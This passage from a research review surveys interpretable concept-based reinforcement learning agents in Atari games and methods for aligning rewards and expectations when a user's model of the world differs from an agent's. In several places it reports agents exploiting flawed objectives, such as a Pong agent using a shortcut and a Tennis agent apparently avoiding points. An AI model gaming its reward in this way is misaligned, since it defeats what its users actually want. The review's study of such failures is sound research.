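They conclude that SCoBots do at least as well as deep agents on all nine games. The scores mostly support this, but guided SCoBots are clearly worse at *Boxing*, where guidance lowered the score by 28 points. This is probably because the designers had pruned the boxers' previous positions, speed and velocity as unimportant, so the guided agent could not tell which way its opponent was moving. The guided *Tennis* score is exactly 0 with no variation, which could mean that the agent had learned to avoid playing points.

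The deep agents were also weak baselines. Blüml and colleagues used the same algorithm, PPO, to train a deep agent with a larger network for ten times as many frames. It scored 8,588 in *Asterix*, far above any SCoBot, and led by even more in *Kangaroo*. So the results support the narrower claim that concept-based agents perform comparably to deep agents when training is short. Nobody has shown whether they would do so over 200 million frames.

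The choice of games also matters. Delfosse and colleagues point out that in *Ms. Pac-Man* an agent must navigate a maze, which a list of objects and distances does not describe. They suggest adding a path-finding algorithm as another source of concepts in future work.

### Where the objects and labels come from

The SCoBots in these experiments got objects' positions from OCAtari, a tool that reads them from the game console's memory almost without error, so they did not have to recognise objects themselves. A hospital cart could not get positions this way because it has no such memory. To imitate a real detector, Delfosse and colleagues hid each object 5% of the time and shifted positions by random errors of about three pixels. Networks that received this noisy data learned nearly as well as before, except in *Kangaroo*. The researchers did not report the same test for the trees.

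Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, built the missing detector, which learns from unlabelled screens to find objects and groups them into classes by appearance. They extracted a set of if-then rules from the trained network instead of a tree, and used the rules' votes to choose the action. For each game, the table shows the average score of the configuration that worked best with rules and detected objects.

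| Game | Network, exact objects | Rules, exact objects | Network, detected objects | Rules, detected objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | 19.0 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 14.4 |
| *Boxing* | 93.0 | 91.2 | 65.0 | 51.8 |

In *Pong*, the fully readable agent that starts from pixels still plays well. In *Boxing*, it loses over 40% of its score, mostly because of the detector. Random noise is a poor simulation of a real detector's mistakes, which follow patterns. In *Skiing*, the detector labelled many trees as the player, which would make every relation involving the player wrong. Grandien and colleagues did not train an agent on that game, partly because of these errors and partly because its reward is delayed.

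Copying a network into rules can also lower the score. With exact objects and no pruning, one *Pong* network won by an average of 17.0 points, while the rules extracted from it lost by an average of 15.8. Pruning irrelevant concepts improved the *Pong* rules considerably, but in *Boxing* it again lowered the score. Each average comes from only five episodes, so small differences mean little, but the 32.8-point drop in *Pong* is large.

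One way to avoid this loss is to train the tree itself. SYMPOL, which Marton and colleagues presented in 2025, adjusts a decision tree by gradient descent during reinforcement learning. There is no network to copy, so the user reads exactly the policy that training produced. However, this doesn't address perception or the choice of concepts, and a directly trained tree could also learn the *Pong* shortcut if the opponent's height were among its inputs.

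If no memory supplies the concepts, a person has to label them, and the usual training method needs a label for every state the agent visits. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *LICORICE*, reduced the number of labels by a factor of 2,000 or more. They write the policy as π(s) = f(g(s)), where g predicts the concepts and f chooses the action, and they train the two parts in turn. The agent plays with its current policy and keeps a random sample of the states it meets, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. Several copies of the concept predictor then label the sample, and the method asks for a true label where they disagree most. For a concept with a few possible values, disagreement is

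α(s) = 1 − (share of copies that give the most common answer).

If three of five copies predict that a door is open and two predict that it is closed, α is 0.4, and if all five agree, it is 0. After training g on the new labels, the method freezes g and improves f with ordinary reinforcement learning. The improved policy reaches new states, and the cycle repeats.

With 300 to 500 labels on three simple tasks, 3,000 on *Boxing* and 5,000 on *Pong*, the agents earned nearly the maximum reward. The method without a label budget used between one and 15 million labels. Each part of the procedure raised the reward on at least one task. Without repeated rounds, the agent earned only 53% of the maximum on a pole-balancing task, and without the disagreement rule, it earned 58% on a task with moving obstacles.

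The labels in these tests again came from the games' source code and memory, whereas a real person would make mistakes. Ye and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the labeller. Agents trained on its labels reached 83% and 88% of the maximum on the two grid-world tasks but less than 25% on the other three. Among those three, GPT-4o got most of the values wrong in *Boxing* and *Pong*. Current models may well do better.

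LICORICE also lets a user correct the agent while it is acting by changing the value of a concept. In one task, where the agent has to open a door, setting the concept "door open" to its true value changed a wrong action into the right one. Ye and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predicted concepts in four tasks and found that reward recovered as they corrected more of them. But f, which chooses actions from the concepts, is still a neural network, so the user can see what the agent takes to be true about the door but not how it uses that information. The fault in *Pong* was in how the agent used its information.

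### Learning what "left of" means

SCoBots also depend on relations that somebody defined in advance, and the right definition of a relation can differ between games. In *Kangaroo*, being left of a ladder is useful only on the same floor. In *Seaquest*, a diver can be to the left at any depth, and in *Skiing* the relevant position is the midpoint between the next two flags. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent learn these definitions while it plays.

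In GRAIL, a relation is a small network that takes the horizontal and vertical offset between two objects and returns a number from 0 to 1, the degree to which the relation holds. If reward alone shaped these networks, nothing would stop the agent from learning "left" and "right" the wrong way round. A language model therefore writes a short program for the ordinary meaning of each relation. For "left of ladder", the program might require that the player is to the left and at most eight pixels higher or lower. Training compares the learned relation with this program at a grid of offsets and adds a penalty, L_CA, for the differences:

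L = L_policy + (1 − γ_CA · t/T) · c · L_CA.

L_policy is the usual training loss, c sets the strength of the penalty, t is the current training step, and T is the last step. If γ_CA is 1, the penalty falls to zero by the end of training. If it is 0, the penalty stays constant.

The learned meanings adapted to each game. "Left" in *Kangaroo* became a set of horizontal bands along the floors, and in *Skiing* it became a diagonal region above each flag, since a skier has to start turning early. Shindo and colleagues report that GRAIL matched or beat agents with handmade relations in a simplified setting. In the full games, they found a trade-off between earning reward and completing the goal.

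The adaptation makes the policy harder to interpret, because a rule such as "go right if the player is left of the ladder" looks the same whatever the network behind "left of" has learned. A user has to inspect the learned region as well as the rule. The meaning of "left of" is also anchored to a language model's estimate of how people in general use the phrase, which may not match how this user does. And the readable rules control only part of the behaviour. GRAIL blends them with an ordinary neural policy, and its *Kangaroo* program gives the neural policy more weight when a monkey or a coconut is close, so the user can read how the agent climbs but not how it decides whether to punch.

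### Sensible concepts, wrong rule

The altered games in HackAtari test whether readable policies hold up when the situation changes. SCoBots lost the least performance of the agents Blüml and colleagues tested, about 20% overall, and lost less than 30% on nine of the 15 games that people also played. Colour changes hardly affected SCoBots or the other agents that work from lists of objects, which is almost guaranteed when the input is coordinates rather than pixels. A detector that recognises objects by appearance, like the one Grandien and colleagues built, might well fail if the paddle turned red.

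Changes to the gameplay are the harder test, and every type of object-based agent still failed on most of them. Blüml and colleagues conclude that working with objects helps but is not enough. An agent with a small relative loss in performance may still play the altered game poorly.

A policy can fail in this way even if every concept in it is relevant. For example, a *Freeway* tree might make the chicken wait whenever a car is within 20 pixels of its path. The rule uses only cars and distances, which are what a person would consider, and it works as long as traffic moves. But if a car is parked near the path, the chicken waits forever, because the rule leaves out the reason for waiting, which is that a car is about to arrive.

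A reader who thought of parked cars could have predicted this failure from the tree, but not from a score or an importance map. Even the *Pong* shortcut became clear only after Delfosse and colleagues, who knew the agent and the game well, had studied the opponent's movements. No user outside the team took part in the experiments, so the evidence shows that a user with the designers' knowledge could make these repairs, but not whether a nurse could find the cleaner in a cart's decision tree. Size can also make a tree hard to read, since one that is ten questions deep can have 1,024 endpoints. Delfosse and colleagues list shallower trees among their plans.

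### Giving the agent reasons

A user can supply reasons during training instead of having to find and repair a policy's faults afterward. Guan, Verma and colleagues introduced one such method, EXPAND, in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Explanation and Context-Aware Data Augmentation* (2021). A trainer labels an agent's action as good or bad and marks the parts of the image that matter to the decision. EXPAND then makes several copies of the image, alters everything outside the marked parts, and trains the agent to judge the action the same way in all of them. On a taxi game and four Atari games, this worked better than good-or-bad labels alone.

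A *Pong* trainer would mark the ball and the agent's own paddle. The agent would then see many versions of the same moment in which the opponent looks different but the right action is the same, which should weaken the shortcut even if nobody has diagnosed it. The disturbance has to be strong enough, since the height of the opponent's paddle is still visible when it is only slightly blurred. Marking a region also conveys only part of the trainer's reason. The agent can learn from the mark to use the ball, but not to move towards where the ball is going. For the same reason, EXPAND could not have corrected the imaginary *Freeway* rule, since the trainer would mark the car anyway.

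*State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) explains an agent's actions in words. It trains a model that places pairs of states and actions in the same numerical space as short explanations based on concepts, for example that a move in the board game Connect Four blocks the opponent from winning. Given a new state and action, the model retrieves the explanation that fits best. During training, the agent earns extra reward when the explanation contains a good concept. After training, users see the explanation so they can understand why the action makes sense. In Connect Four and a simulated moon landing, agents learned faster, and people who saw the explanations performed the task better.

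That second result is direct evidence about users, which the SCoBots experiments lack. But as Ye and colleagues note, the policy in State2Explanation is not strictly a function of the concepts. An agent could block the opponent for some other reason, and the model would still retrieve "blocks a win", because the explanation describes the move, not the computation behind it. A person can learn good play from such explanations and still be wrong about what the agent will do next. A SCoBot's tree, by contrast, is the actual policy, whether or not anyone learns from it.

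Explanations can also expose a wrong reward before an agent acts on it. Suppose a designer ranks recorded trips of the hospital cart, and every highly ranked trip avoids the open consulting room but also uses the corridor with the blue floor. A reward for avoiding the room and a reward for blue floors would both fit the rankings. In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023), Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein describe an agent that infers a reward from ranked examples and then explains it, for instance by showing which features contributed most to a trip's score. A tester passes or fails the explanation. If it fails, the agent offers alternative explanations, and the tester's response becomes new training data for the reward. In five test domains, this procedure detected misaligned rewards and improved them.

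A designer who saw "blue floor" at the top of the list would know that the reward was wrong without inventing a building with different floors. The check therefore takes less work than a HackAtari-style test and can be done earlier. However, it covers only the reward, and the *CoinRun* agents went wrong even though their reward was correct. It also relies on the tester's understanding of the task, so a tester who thinks the ward is locked could reject a sound explanation for a reward that sends the cart through it.

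## When the user and the agent have different models of the world

A tester who believes that an open ward is locked knows what they want but is mistaken about the building. Such beliefs affect an agent before anyone tests it, because people rely on them when deciding what to ask for. A user who sets a reward starts with outcomes they want to achieve or avoid. They think of a reward, imagine what an agent that maximised it would do, and accept the reward if they like what they imagine. The nurse could do all this carefully and still choose the wrong reward, because rewarding fast delivery seems harmless to someone who thinks no cart can get through the ward.

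The user's model is what the user believes about which actions are possible and what they lead to. The agent has its own model, and researchers who study differences between the two models mostly treat the agent's as correct.

### A plan the robot cannot follow

*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) removes rewards and chance from the problem to show that it would remain without them. In the paper's example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The nearest leaves are poor ones at the bottom of a cupboard, and a robot looking for the shortest plan will use them. The user wants good leaves and suggests a plan in which the robot fetches the ladder, puts it by the cupboard, climbs it, takes down the good leaves and makes the tea. The user doesn't know that this robot cannot climb ladders. The robot cannot follow the plan, but the plan is still informative because, in the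 user's model, it ends in a situation the user would be happy with.

A state in this setting is a list of facts that hold, and a goal is a set of facts that should hold at the end. Let G_H be the goal the user stated and G* everything the user actually wants. The stated goal is misaligned if some sequence of actions open to the robot achieves G_H but not G*. Now let S be all the facts that would hold, in the user's model, after the user's plan. Then

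G_H ⊆ G* ⊆ S,

since the stated goal is part of what the user wants, and the user believes the plan would deliver all of it. A robot that can bring about every fact in S will satisfy the user without ever learning what G* is. The tea robot can't, because S includes the fact that the robot used the ladder, so it has to ask questions.

"Is that all you want?" would be a poor question. Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that nobody would think to specify that tea needs water, because nobody imagines making it any other way. The same person can easily say whether they would mind tea without water. The robot therefore asks about one fact at a time, starting with those most likely to settle whether it can achieve the goal. It estimates the chance that a fact f matters from the length of the user's plan:

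p(f ∈ G*) ∝ e^(−β·|C − C_f|).

C is the number of actions in the user's plan, C_f is the number in the shortest plan that would achieve both the stated goal and f in the user's model, and β reflects how closely the robot expects people to stick to shortest plans. The user's plan has five actions, although two would be enough for plain tea (take the nearest leaves, make the tea). Tea with good leaves needs all five, so with β = 1 good leaves get a weight of e⁰, or 1. Water gets only e⁻³, or about 0.05, because tea with water needs just two actions, which doesn't explain why the user's plan has three more.

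"The robot used the ladder" also gets a weight of 1. Plan length doesn't distinguish the good leaves from the means of reaching them, so only the user can say that the ladder doesn't matter. Once the user has said so, the robot chooses its own way to reach the good leaves. It may still drag the ladder to the cupboard, because the ladder being there is also a fact in S and the user hasn't said that this fact doesn't matter. In this example the algorithm needed 4.2 questions on average, and never more than eight.

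Mechergui and Sreedharan also tried it on 25 standard planning problems. They deleted one condition from each stated goal and gave a simulated user a model in which some actions had fewer requirements and side effects than they really had. In 13 problems the robot could achieve everything in S, so it asked no questions. Across the other 12 combined, it asked roughly 63% of the possible questions. Most of the reduction in questions therefore came from problems where the robot didn't need to know what the user wanted. One problem about planetary rovers took 29 questions on average, more than most people would put up with.

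Goal alignment concerns only outcomes. The robot may fetch the leaves in a way that surprises the user, unless the user's goal also covers how the robot does it. Matching outcomes alone would not resolve the nurse's complaint about Route 2.

### Expectation alignment

Later in 2024 Mechergui and Sreedharan, in *Expectation Alignment*, extended the idea to decision processes with chance and rewards. They describe expectations in terms of how often an agent visits a state, which they call its occupancy frequency. For a policy π it is

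x(s) = (1 − γ)·[P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + …],

where P(s₂ = s), for example, is the probability that the agent is in state s after two steps. The factor 1 − γ scales the result so that the frequencies of all states add up to 1. A state the agent never visits has a frequency of 0.

An expectation is then a triple ⟨S_e, O, k⟩, made up of a set of states, a comparison such as = or >, and a number between 0 and 1. The nurse's expectations might include ⟨{ward}, =, 0⟩, meaning that the cart never enters the ward, and ⟨{delivery point}, >, 0⟩, meaning that it sometimes reaches the delivery point. A cart that delivered on one trip in a hundred would meet the second expectation, so a user who needs reliability has to set k higher. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume only that this notation can express what people expect, not that people think in such triples.

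Let E be the set of all the user's expectations, D_H the user's model of the task without any reward, and D_R the agent's. A planning function gives the policies the user thinks the agent might choose under a given reward.

| Term | Condition | Model used to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Human-sufficient reward | Every policy the user thinks the agent might choose meets every expectation in E | D_H |
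| Misspecified reward | The reward is human-sufficient, but at least one optimal policy breaks an expectation in E | D_R |
| Expectation-aligned policy | The policy meets every expectation in E | D_R |

On these definitions a reward is not misspecified in itself, but only for a particular pair of models. If someone unlocks the ward without telling the nurse, a reward that was fine yesterday is misspecified today. An expectation-aligned policy also need not be the one that earns the most reward. (Researchers on chatbots use the same phrase more loosely. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* introduces a benchmark for whether language models give people what they were hoping for.)

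### Two switches

Mechergui and Sreedharan use these definitions to argue that looking for a person's "true" reward can be a mistake. In Theorem 1, they state that for some pairs of models and some expectations, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. If so, a designer could not always answer the nurse by writing a better reward.

The proof uses an agent that can press one of two switches. The right switch leads to a safe end state and the left switch to an unsafe one. The user wants the agent to reach the safe state but believes the left switch is the safe one.

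Suppose first that the reward depends on which switch the agent presses. The user will accept a reward only if it makes pressing left optimal, because pressing right leads to disaster in the user's model. The agent then presses left and ends up in the unsafe state. A reward that favours pressing right would avoid this, but the user would reject it. If the rewards are equal, pressing left is still optimal, so the agent may do it. So no reward satisfies both models, as the theorem requires.

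Suppose instead that the reward depends on the state the agent reaches, with 1 for the safe state and 0 for the unsafe one. The user expects the agent to press left and arrive safely, and accepts. The agent has a more accurate model, so it presses right and arrives safely. This reward is human-sufficient and not misspecified, so this version of the example does not show that a human-sufficient reward can be misspecified.

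The paper's formal definitions allow this second kind of reward, because a reward depends on both the state and the action. A state's occupancy frequency is a sum over the actions the agent takes in it, so the agent must have some action in the safe state, even if only "wait", for that state to count as visited. A designer can therefore reward waiting there. An earlier version of the paper, *Handling Reward Misspecification in the Presence of Expectation Mismatch* (2024), sketches a different proof with the same weakness. There, the user wants the agent to visit at least one of several states, and the two models disagree about which of them risk a slip into a forbidden state. Rewarding all the wanted states and heavily penalising the forbidden ones works in both models.

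The theorem is nevertheless true. Suppose a cart must keep patrolling two rooms, using one button to change rooms and another to stay. With γ = 0.9, a cart that changes rooms at every step has frequencies of 0.53 and 0.47, and no other fixed rule meets the expectation "at least 0.4 in each room". The user again has the buttons reversed and thinks the left one moves the cart. Per step, patrolling earns the average of the two rewards for moving, while staying put earns the reward for staying in that room. (Discounting changes the averages slightly, but not the condition that follows.) For patrolling to be the only optimal policy, the two rewards for moving must add up to more than the two for staying. The left button must therefore have the larger total reward in the user's model, and the right button must have it in the agent's model. No reward based on the present room and the button can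 satisfy both conditions, and if the totals are equal, staying put is also optimal.

Even here, a designer can solve the problem by recording the previous room in the state and rewarding the cart whenever it has just changed rooms. Patrolling is then best under both models. The theorem rules out rewards based on things, such as which button is pressed, whose consequences the user and the agent disagree about. A defender of the reward-centred account can fairly reply that a good reward describes outcomes instead.

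People often don't write rewards that way, though. Mechergui and Sreedharan cite evidence that people reward their own strategies as well as their goals, as the designers of the guided *Kangaroo* agent did when they rewarded its route floor by floor. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a related result about rewards learned from human judgements. If people rate a state partly by what they expect it to lead to, the learned reward mixes means with ends. In the paper's main example, even a slight mixture produces a severely misaligned policy.

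The nurse's case is harder to fix. A penalty for entering the ward would work in both models, but the nurse has no reason to add it, because in the nurse's model the agent behaves exactly the same with or without the penalty.

Mechergui and Sreedharan also conclude that their theorem rules out inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and others introduced in 2017. This method assumes that the reward a designer wrote led to good behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind, and treats it as evidence about the true reward. The agent infers which true rewards would explain the designer's choice and plans with those instead of taking the written reward literally. The theorem limits this method but does not refute it, because a single reward often does work in both models. Inverse reward design would still have to choose between the nurse's two equivalent rewards, and the written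 reward alone provides little basis for that choice.

### Working backwards from the reward

Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm tries to recover the expectations behind the reward the user wrote, rather than search for a true reward. It assumes that the agent knows the user's model, that the user correctly works out the optimal policies in that model, and that every expectation is either "never visit this state" or "visit this state".

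Under these assumptions, if some optimal policy in the user's model visited a forbidden state, the user would have noticed and chosen a different reward. So the forbidden states must be among those that no optimal policy in that model visits. Likewise, the states the user wants visited must be among those that every optimal policy visits. Both sets usually include too many states, because optimal policies also avoid or pass through many states the user doesn't care about.

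The algorithm builds the lists with linear programs, which find the best values for a set of quantities subject to linear constraints. Here the quantities are frequencies x(s, a), one for each state and action. To be achievable by some policy, they must balance in every state:

Σ_a x(s, a) = (1 − γ)·[s is the start] + γ Σ_{s′,a} x(s′, a)·P(s | s′, a).

The left side is how often the agent is in s, and the right side is how often it starts or arrives there. Another constraint sets the total reward equal to the best achievable, which leaves only optimal policies. For each state, one program finds the optimal policy that visits it most. If that policy never visits the state, the state goes on the list of possible forbidden states. Another program searches for an optimal policy that never visits the state. If none exists, the state goes on the list of possible goals.

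The agent then turns to its own model and looks for a policy that satisfies both lists at once. This may be impossible, so each state s gets a slack variable d_s ≥ 0 that measures how far the policy falls short, and the program makes the total slack as small as possible. For a possible forbidden state the constraint is x(s) − d_s = 0, so any visit creates slack. For a possible goal, both versions of the paper print the constraint

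x(s) + d_s ≥ 0.

This must be a slip. Neither term can be negative, so the constraint always holds, even for a cart that never leaves its charging point. The constraint for goals the user has confirmed has the same fault. Both need a small positive lower bound ε instead of zero, so that an unvisited goal creates slack. ε must also be small enough that reaching a distant goal satisfies the constraint. With γ = 0.9, a state that the agent visits once, after 20 steps, has a frequency of 0.012.

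If the total slack is zero, the agent has a policy that meets every possible expectation and can use it without asking the user anything. Otherwise, the states with positive slack are the conflicts, and the agent asks the user whether it needs to avoid or visit them. It makes the constraint strict if the user says yes and removes it if the user says no. The agent then solves the program again, repeating this process until it finds a policy with no slack or establishes that none exists.

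Suppose the nurse had written the hospital cart's reward and the delivery sensor were not faulty. The best route in the nurse's model is Route 3, which avoids the ward, so the ward goes on the list of possible forbidden states even though the nurse never mentioned it. Route 3 is also possible in the cart's model, so the cart takes it without asking anything. If a cleaning crew blocked Route 3, the cart would face a conflict and might ask whether it had to avoid the ward. The nurse could answer easily, despite never having thought to raise the question.

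The same example shows the method's limit. Route 3 passes the open consulting room, and since the nurse's best route goes that way, the algorithm infers that the nurse has no objection to passing it. It lists the room as a possible goal and the private corridor on Route 4 as a possible forbidden state. If users overlook their own values when writing the reward, the cart's behaviour won't reflect those values either. Mechergui and Sreedharan state that they aim to match behaviour to the user's expectations, and they leave wider social values as a separate problem.

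The final program minimises only slack, so it does not favour faster policies among those that meet every expectation. Real users also do not plan perfectly. An appendix covers a user who might expect any sufficiently good policy, not just an optimal one. This makes both lists longer and would tend to add questions.

### Results on small grids

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid. The simulated user had a false belief about each one. In one, the user did not know about a moving walkway, and in others the user was wrong about obstacles, doors, terrain or open paths. They generated five versions of each grid at four sizes. The table gives averages for the smallest and largest sizes, and its last column shows results for a modified form of inverse reward design.

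| Domain | Grid sizes | Questions asked | Expectations broken by the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 4×4 → 11×11 | 2.2 → 14.3 | 1.6 → 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 4×4 → 11×11 | 2.4 → 11.8 | 1.4 → 6.0 |
| Four Rooms | 5×5 → 12×12 | 1.4 → 4.4 | 1.4 → 1.0 |
| Puddle | 5×5 → 11×11 | 3.0 → 2.4 | 1.1 → 1.3 |
| Maze | 3×3 → 9×9 | 1.7 → 7.5 | 1.0 → 1.4 |

Fourteen questions is far fewer than one for each of the 121 squares on an 11×11 grid. Even the largest problems took under four minutes. Mechergui and Sreedharan report no broken expectations for their own method because they consider this guaranteed, but the guarantee depends on the corrected goal constraint. If their code used the constraint as printed, it would not have queried the user about unvisited goals, and the true question counts would be higher than those reported.

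The baseline was weak because the researchers left out the step in the original inverse reward design that calculates a probability for each possible true reward, which takes a lot of computation. They gave the baseline the two lists from their own algorithm, with a high reward for every possible goal and a penalty for every possible forbidden state, and had it maximise the total. It therefore treated every guess as a real expectation, traded the guesses off against one another, and could not ask the user which were real. The expectations it broke show that asking helps, but they are little evidence of how well the original inverse reward design would do. A rival method that does ask questions solved no problems within 30 minutes, so it is unknown whether another method would have needed fewer questions.

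Outside a grid world, the harder assumption to meet is that the agent knows the user's model. The cart would need to know that the nurse believes the ward is locked, and if it knew that, it could tell the nurse that the ward is open. Mechergui and Sreedharan cite existing methods for learning what a person believes about a task, but didn't combine them with the algorithm. Errors in the estimate of the user's beliefs would carry over into both lists.

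### What the user thinks is inevitable

*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, including Sreedharan, 2026) relaxes this assumption. For example, a tourist asks an agent for a way to get to a famous art museum. The tourist doesn't know that the city has a metro, so they expect to cross the river and pass through the centre, which they are looking forward to seeing. Because some of the roads are under construction, the agent plans a trip by metro. The tourist reaches the museum but doesn't get to see the centre on the way.

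The tourist left out the centre because every route they could imagine went through it. Tulli and colleagues call a state that lies on every path from the start to the goal a bottleneck state. An implicit subgoal is a bottleneck in the user's model that the user wants the agent to visit. Implicit subgoals cover only half of what expectation alignment does, because it also deals with places, like the ward, that the user assumes the agent can't visit.

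The agent starts with a set of models the user might have, rather than one known user model. To test whether a state is a bottleneck in one of them, it gives the goal a reward and the state a larger penalty, then computes the best achievable value. If the value is positive, some path reaches the goal without passing through the state, so the state is not a bottleneck. The test depends only on which moves are possible, not on their probabilities. Models that allow the same moves can therefore be treated as one, and even an infinite set reduces to a finite number of cases.

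Tulli and colleagues call their assumption about the user weak because the set of models the user might have can include every model that the states allow. But with a set that large, the agent would have to treat every place as a possible subgoal, since for any place we can imagine a city where all routes to the museum pass through it. The less the agent knows about the user's beliefs, the more candidate subgoals it has and the more questions it may have to ask.

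Next the agent checks which candidates it can visit on a single trip. If it can visit all of them, it does so without asking. If not, it chooses its questions to minimise the number it expects to ask. Suppose the candidates are a bridge, the centre and a market, but the bridge is closed and the agent has time for only one of the other two. The agent asks about the bridge first. If the tourist insists on it, the agent reports that the trip is impossible. If not, the agent asks about the centre, and asks about the market only if the tourist wants to see the centre. With even odds on every answer, this takes 1 + ½(1 + ½) = 1.75 questions on average, compared with three if the agent asks about every candidate. Tulli and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal strategy that starts with the states the agent cannot reach at all, such as the closed bridge. The agent has to settle those questions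 before it can commit to any plan, and an early answer may make the other questions unnecessary.

They compared this targeted strategy with asking about every bottleneck, again on small grids. Each cell below gives the average number of questions, first for the targeted strategy and then for the exhaustive one.

| Domain | 16 states | 36 states | 64 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2.6 / 3.9 | 3.8 / 6.8 | 3.2 / 11.6 |
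| Four Rooms | 2.0 / 3.7 | 3.2 / 3.7 | 3.2 / 3.2 |
| Puddle | 3.3 / 4.8 | 4.3 / 7.7 | 3.2 / 11.6 |
| Rocks | 2.5 / 4.8 | 4.1 / 6.9 | 3.2 / 11.6 |

The raw counts are safer to rely on than the percentages in the paper, which lists a 0% reduction for the smallest Four Rooms grid beside counts of 2.0 and 3.7. Oddly, three different domains also have identical averages at 64 states, and each setting had only three runs. It is still plausible that exhaustive questioning takes longer as the number of bottlenecks grows, while the targeted strategy stays at two to four questions. The targeted strategy saves few questions in Four Rooms, which has few bottlenecks. Computing time may be a bigger constraint than the number of questions, since one stage of the method took about five minutes on a grid of 64 squares.

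Of the experiments on mismatched models, only this one also involved people. Tulli and colleagues showed 54 online participants two robots, one that asked about every possible location or action and one that asked a single targeted question. For 28 participants, the robot was a tour guide, and they wanted to pass the port on the way to a museum, believing that the only way there was by ferry. The other 26 asked an office robot for coffee and expected dark roast because they believed the robot couldn't reach the light roast. Participants watched videos of each robot asking its questions and carrying out the task, then chose which one they would buy.

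Of the 54 people, 37 (68.5%) chose the robot that asked the targeted question and 17 chose the one that asked about everything, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). The preference was clearer for the tour guide, where 20 of 28 people chose the targeted question over 22 questions, than in the office, where 17 of 26 chose it over five. The office result on its own was not statistically significant. People may have preferred the targeted question because it left them fewer questions to answer, so a harder test would have compared it with a single question chosen some other way.

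Only 68.1% of participants' answers matched the best course of action, and nearly everyone got a question about loading coffee beans wrong. Tulli and colleagues take these errors as a sign that people's assumptions differ from the best way for a robot to act. But their method, like expectation alignment, treats every answer as correct. If people answer questions about the robot's task using the same mistaken model that led them to leave something out, even a well-chosen question can get a wrong answer.

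## Feedback that depends on what the user believes

Most agents that learn from people ask which of two pieces of behaviour is better, rather than asking about one place or fact at a time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that these comparisons can replace a missing reward, because someone who could not give a paragraph of text a meaningful score can still reliably say which of two paragraphs they prefer. Christiano and colleagues trained agents this way in 2017, and it became the main form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). But a person's choice depends partly on what they think the agent has just done and what they expect it to do next, so an algorithm that ignores those beliefs can misinterpret an honest answer.

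### What a comparison measures

In this form of reward modelling, people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, or pairs of answers from a chatbot, and the reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that, for language models, training also penalises the policy for drifting too far from its starting model.

To get from choices to rewards, the program needs a preference model, an assumed formula linking a person's choice between two behaviours to what that person wants. The usual one gives each clip a total G, the discounted sum of the rewards in it, and assumes that

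P(clip 1 over clip 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(G₁ − G₂)).

The number α sets how consistent people's choices are. When α is 0, they choose at random, and when it is very large, they always pick the higher total. The program adjusts its estimated rewards to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

Knox and colleagues proposed a different total, which counts how good each decision was instead of what it happened to earn. They replace the reward at each step with the advantage of the action,

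A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

where Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, and V*(s) is the return from acting optimally straight away. The best action has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one, so the total measures regret.

Both models leave out what people believe about the agent. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) keep the form of the regret model but drop its assumption that people imagine optimal behavior. In their belief-based model, a person judges an action by its advantage under the policy they expect the agent to follow.

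Their example is a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. Suppose arriving by the cliff road is worth 10, arriving by the inland road is worth 8, and going over the edge is worth −90. Each clip shows only an uneventful first stretch of road, with no reward. With α = 1 and no discounting, the three models predict quite different choices.

| Preference model | Total for cliff clip | Total for inland clip | Chance of choosing the cliff clip |
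|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Regret | 0 | −2 | 88% |
| Belief-based, with a 4% chance of falling | −2 | 0 | 12% |

The last row assumes that the imagined car would normally go inland. A 4% chance of falling reduces the value of the cliff road to 6, and any chance above 2% makes the inland road better. The clips and the person's wishes are the same in every row.

The car could fall because it copies the clip imperfectly, or because it copies the clip well and makes a mistake later. Dandekar and colleagues point out that the second can happen even if the car's later actions are deterministic, because the person comparing the clips can influence only the actions shown in them. Someone who prefers the cliff clip because they assume perfect driving may therefore teach a mediocre driver to take the cliff road.

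### The cost of misjudging an agent

Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief for a person to hold about an agent when comparing a fixed set of pairs of its clips. It is one that would lead the person to give labels that produce the best policy training can get from those pairs, though that policy may be well short of optimal. If the pairs were unlimited, the choices noiseless and the agent able to learn any policy, it would be right to assume that the agent plays optimally.

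Their theorem limits how much a departure from the ideal can cost. Let π* be the best policy that training could have produced, and J a policy's expected return. If a person misjudges the value of one action in one state by δ, the resulting policy π_δ satisfies

J(π_δ) ≥ J(π*) − δ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, misjudging an action by 2 lowers the return by at most 20. The theorem applies to a small world where the agent can store a separate action for every state, each clip shows a single action, and people choose without noise.

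The proof starts from the fact that a small error changes nothing, because the agent's action in a state depends only on which action comes out on top. If the error is large enough to put the wrong action first, the new policy differs from π* in that state, s′, and nowhere else. A standard identity then gives the difference in return as

J(π_δ) − J(π*) = d(s′)/(1 − γ) · [Q(s′, a′) − Q(s′, π*(s′))].

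Here a′ is the wrongly chosen action, Q is the value of an action if the agent follows π* afterwards, and d(s′) is the new policy's occupancy frequency for s′. An error of δ can't reverse a gap larger than δ, so the bracketed term is at least −δ. Since d(s′) is at most 1, the bound follows.

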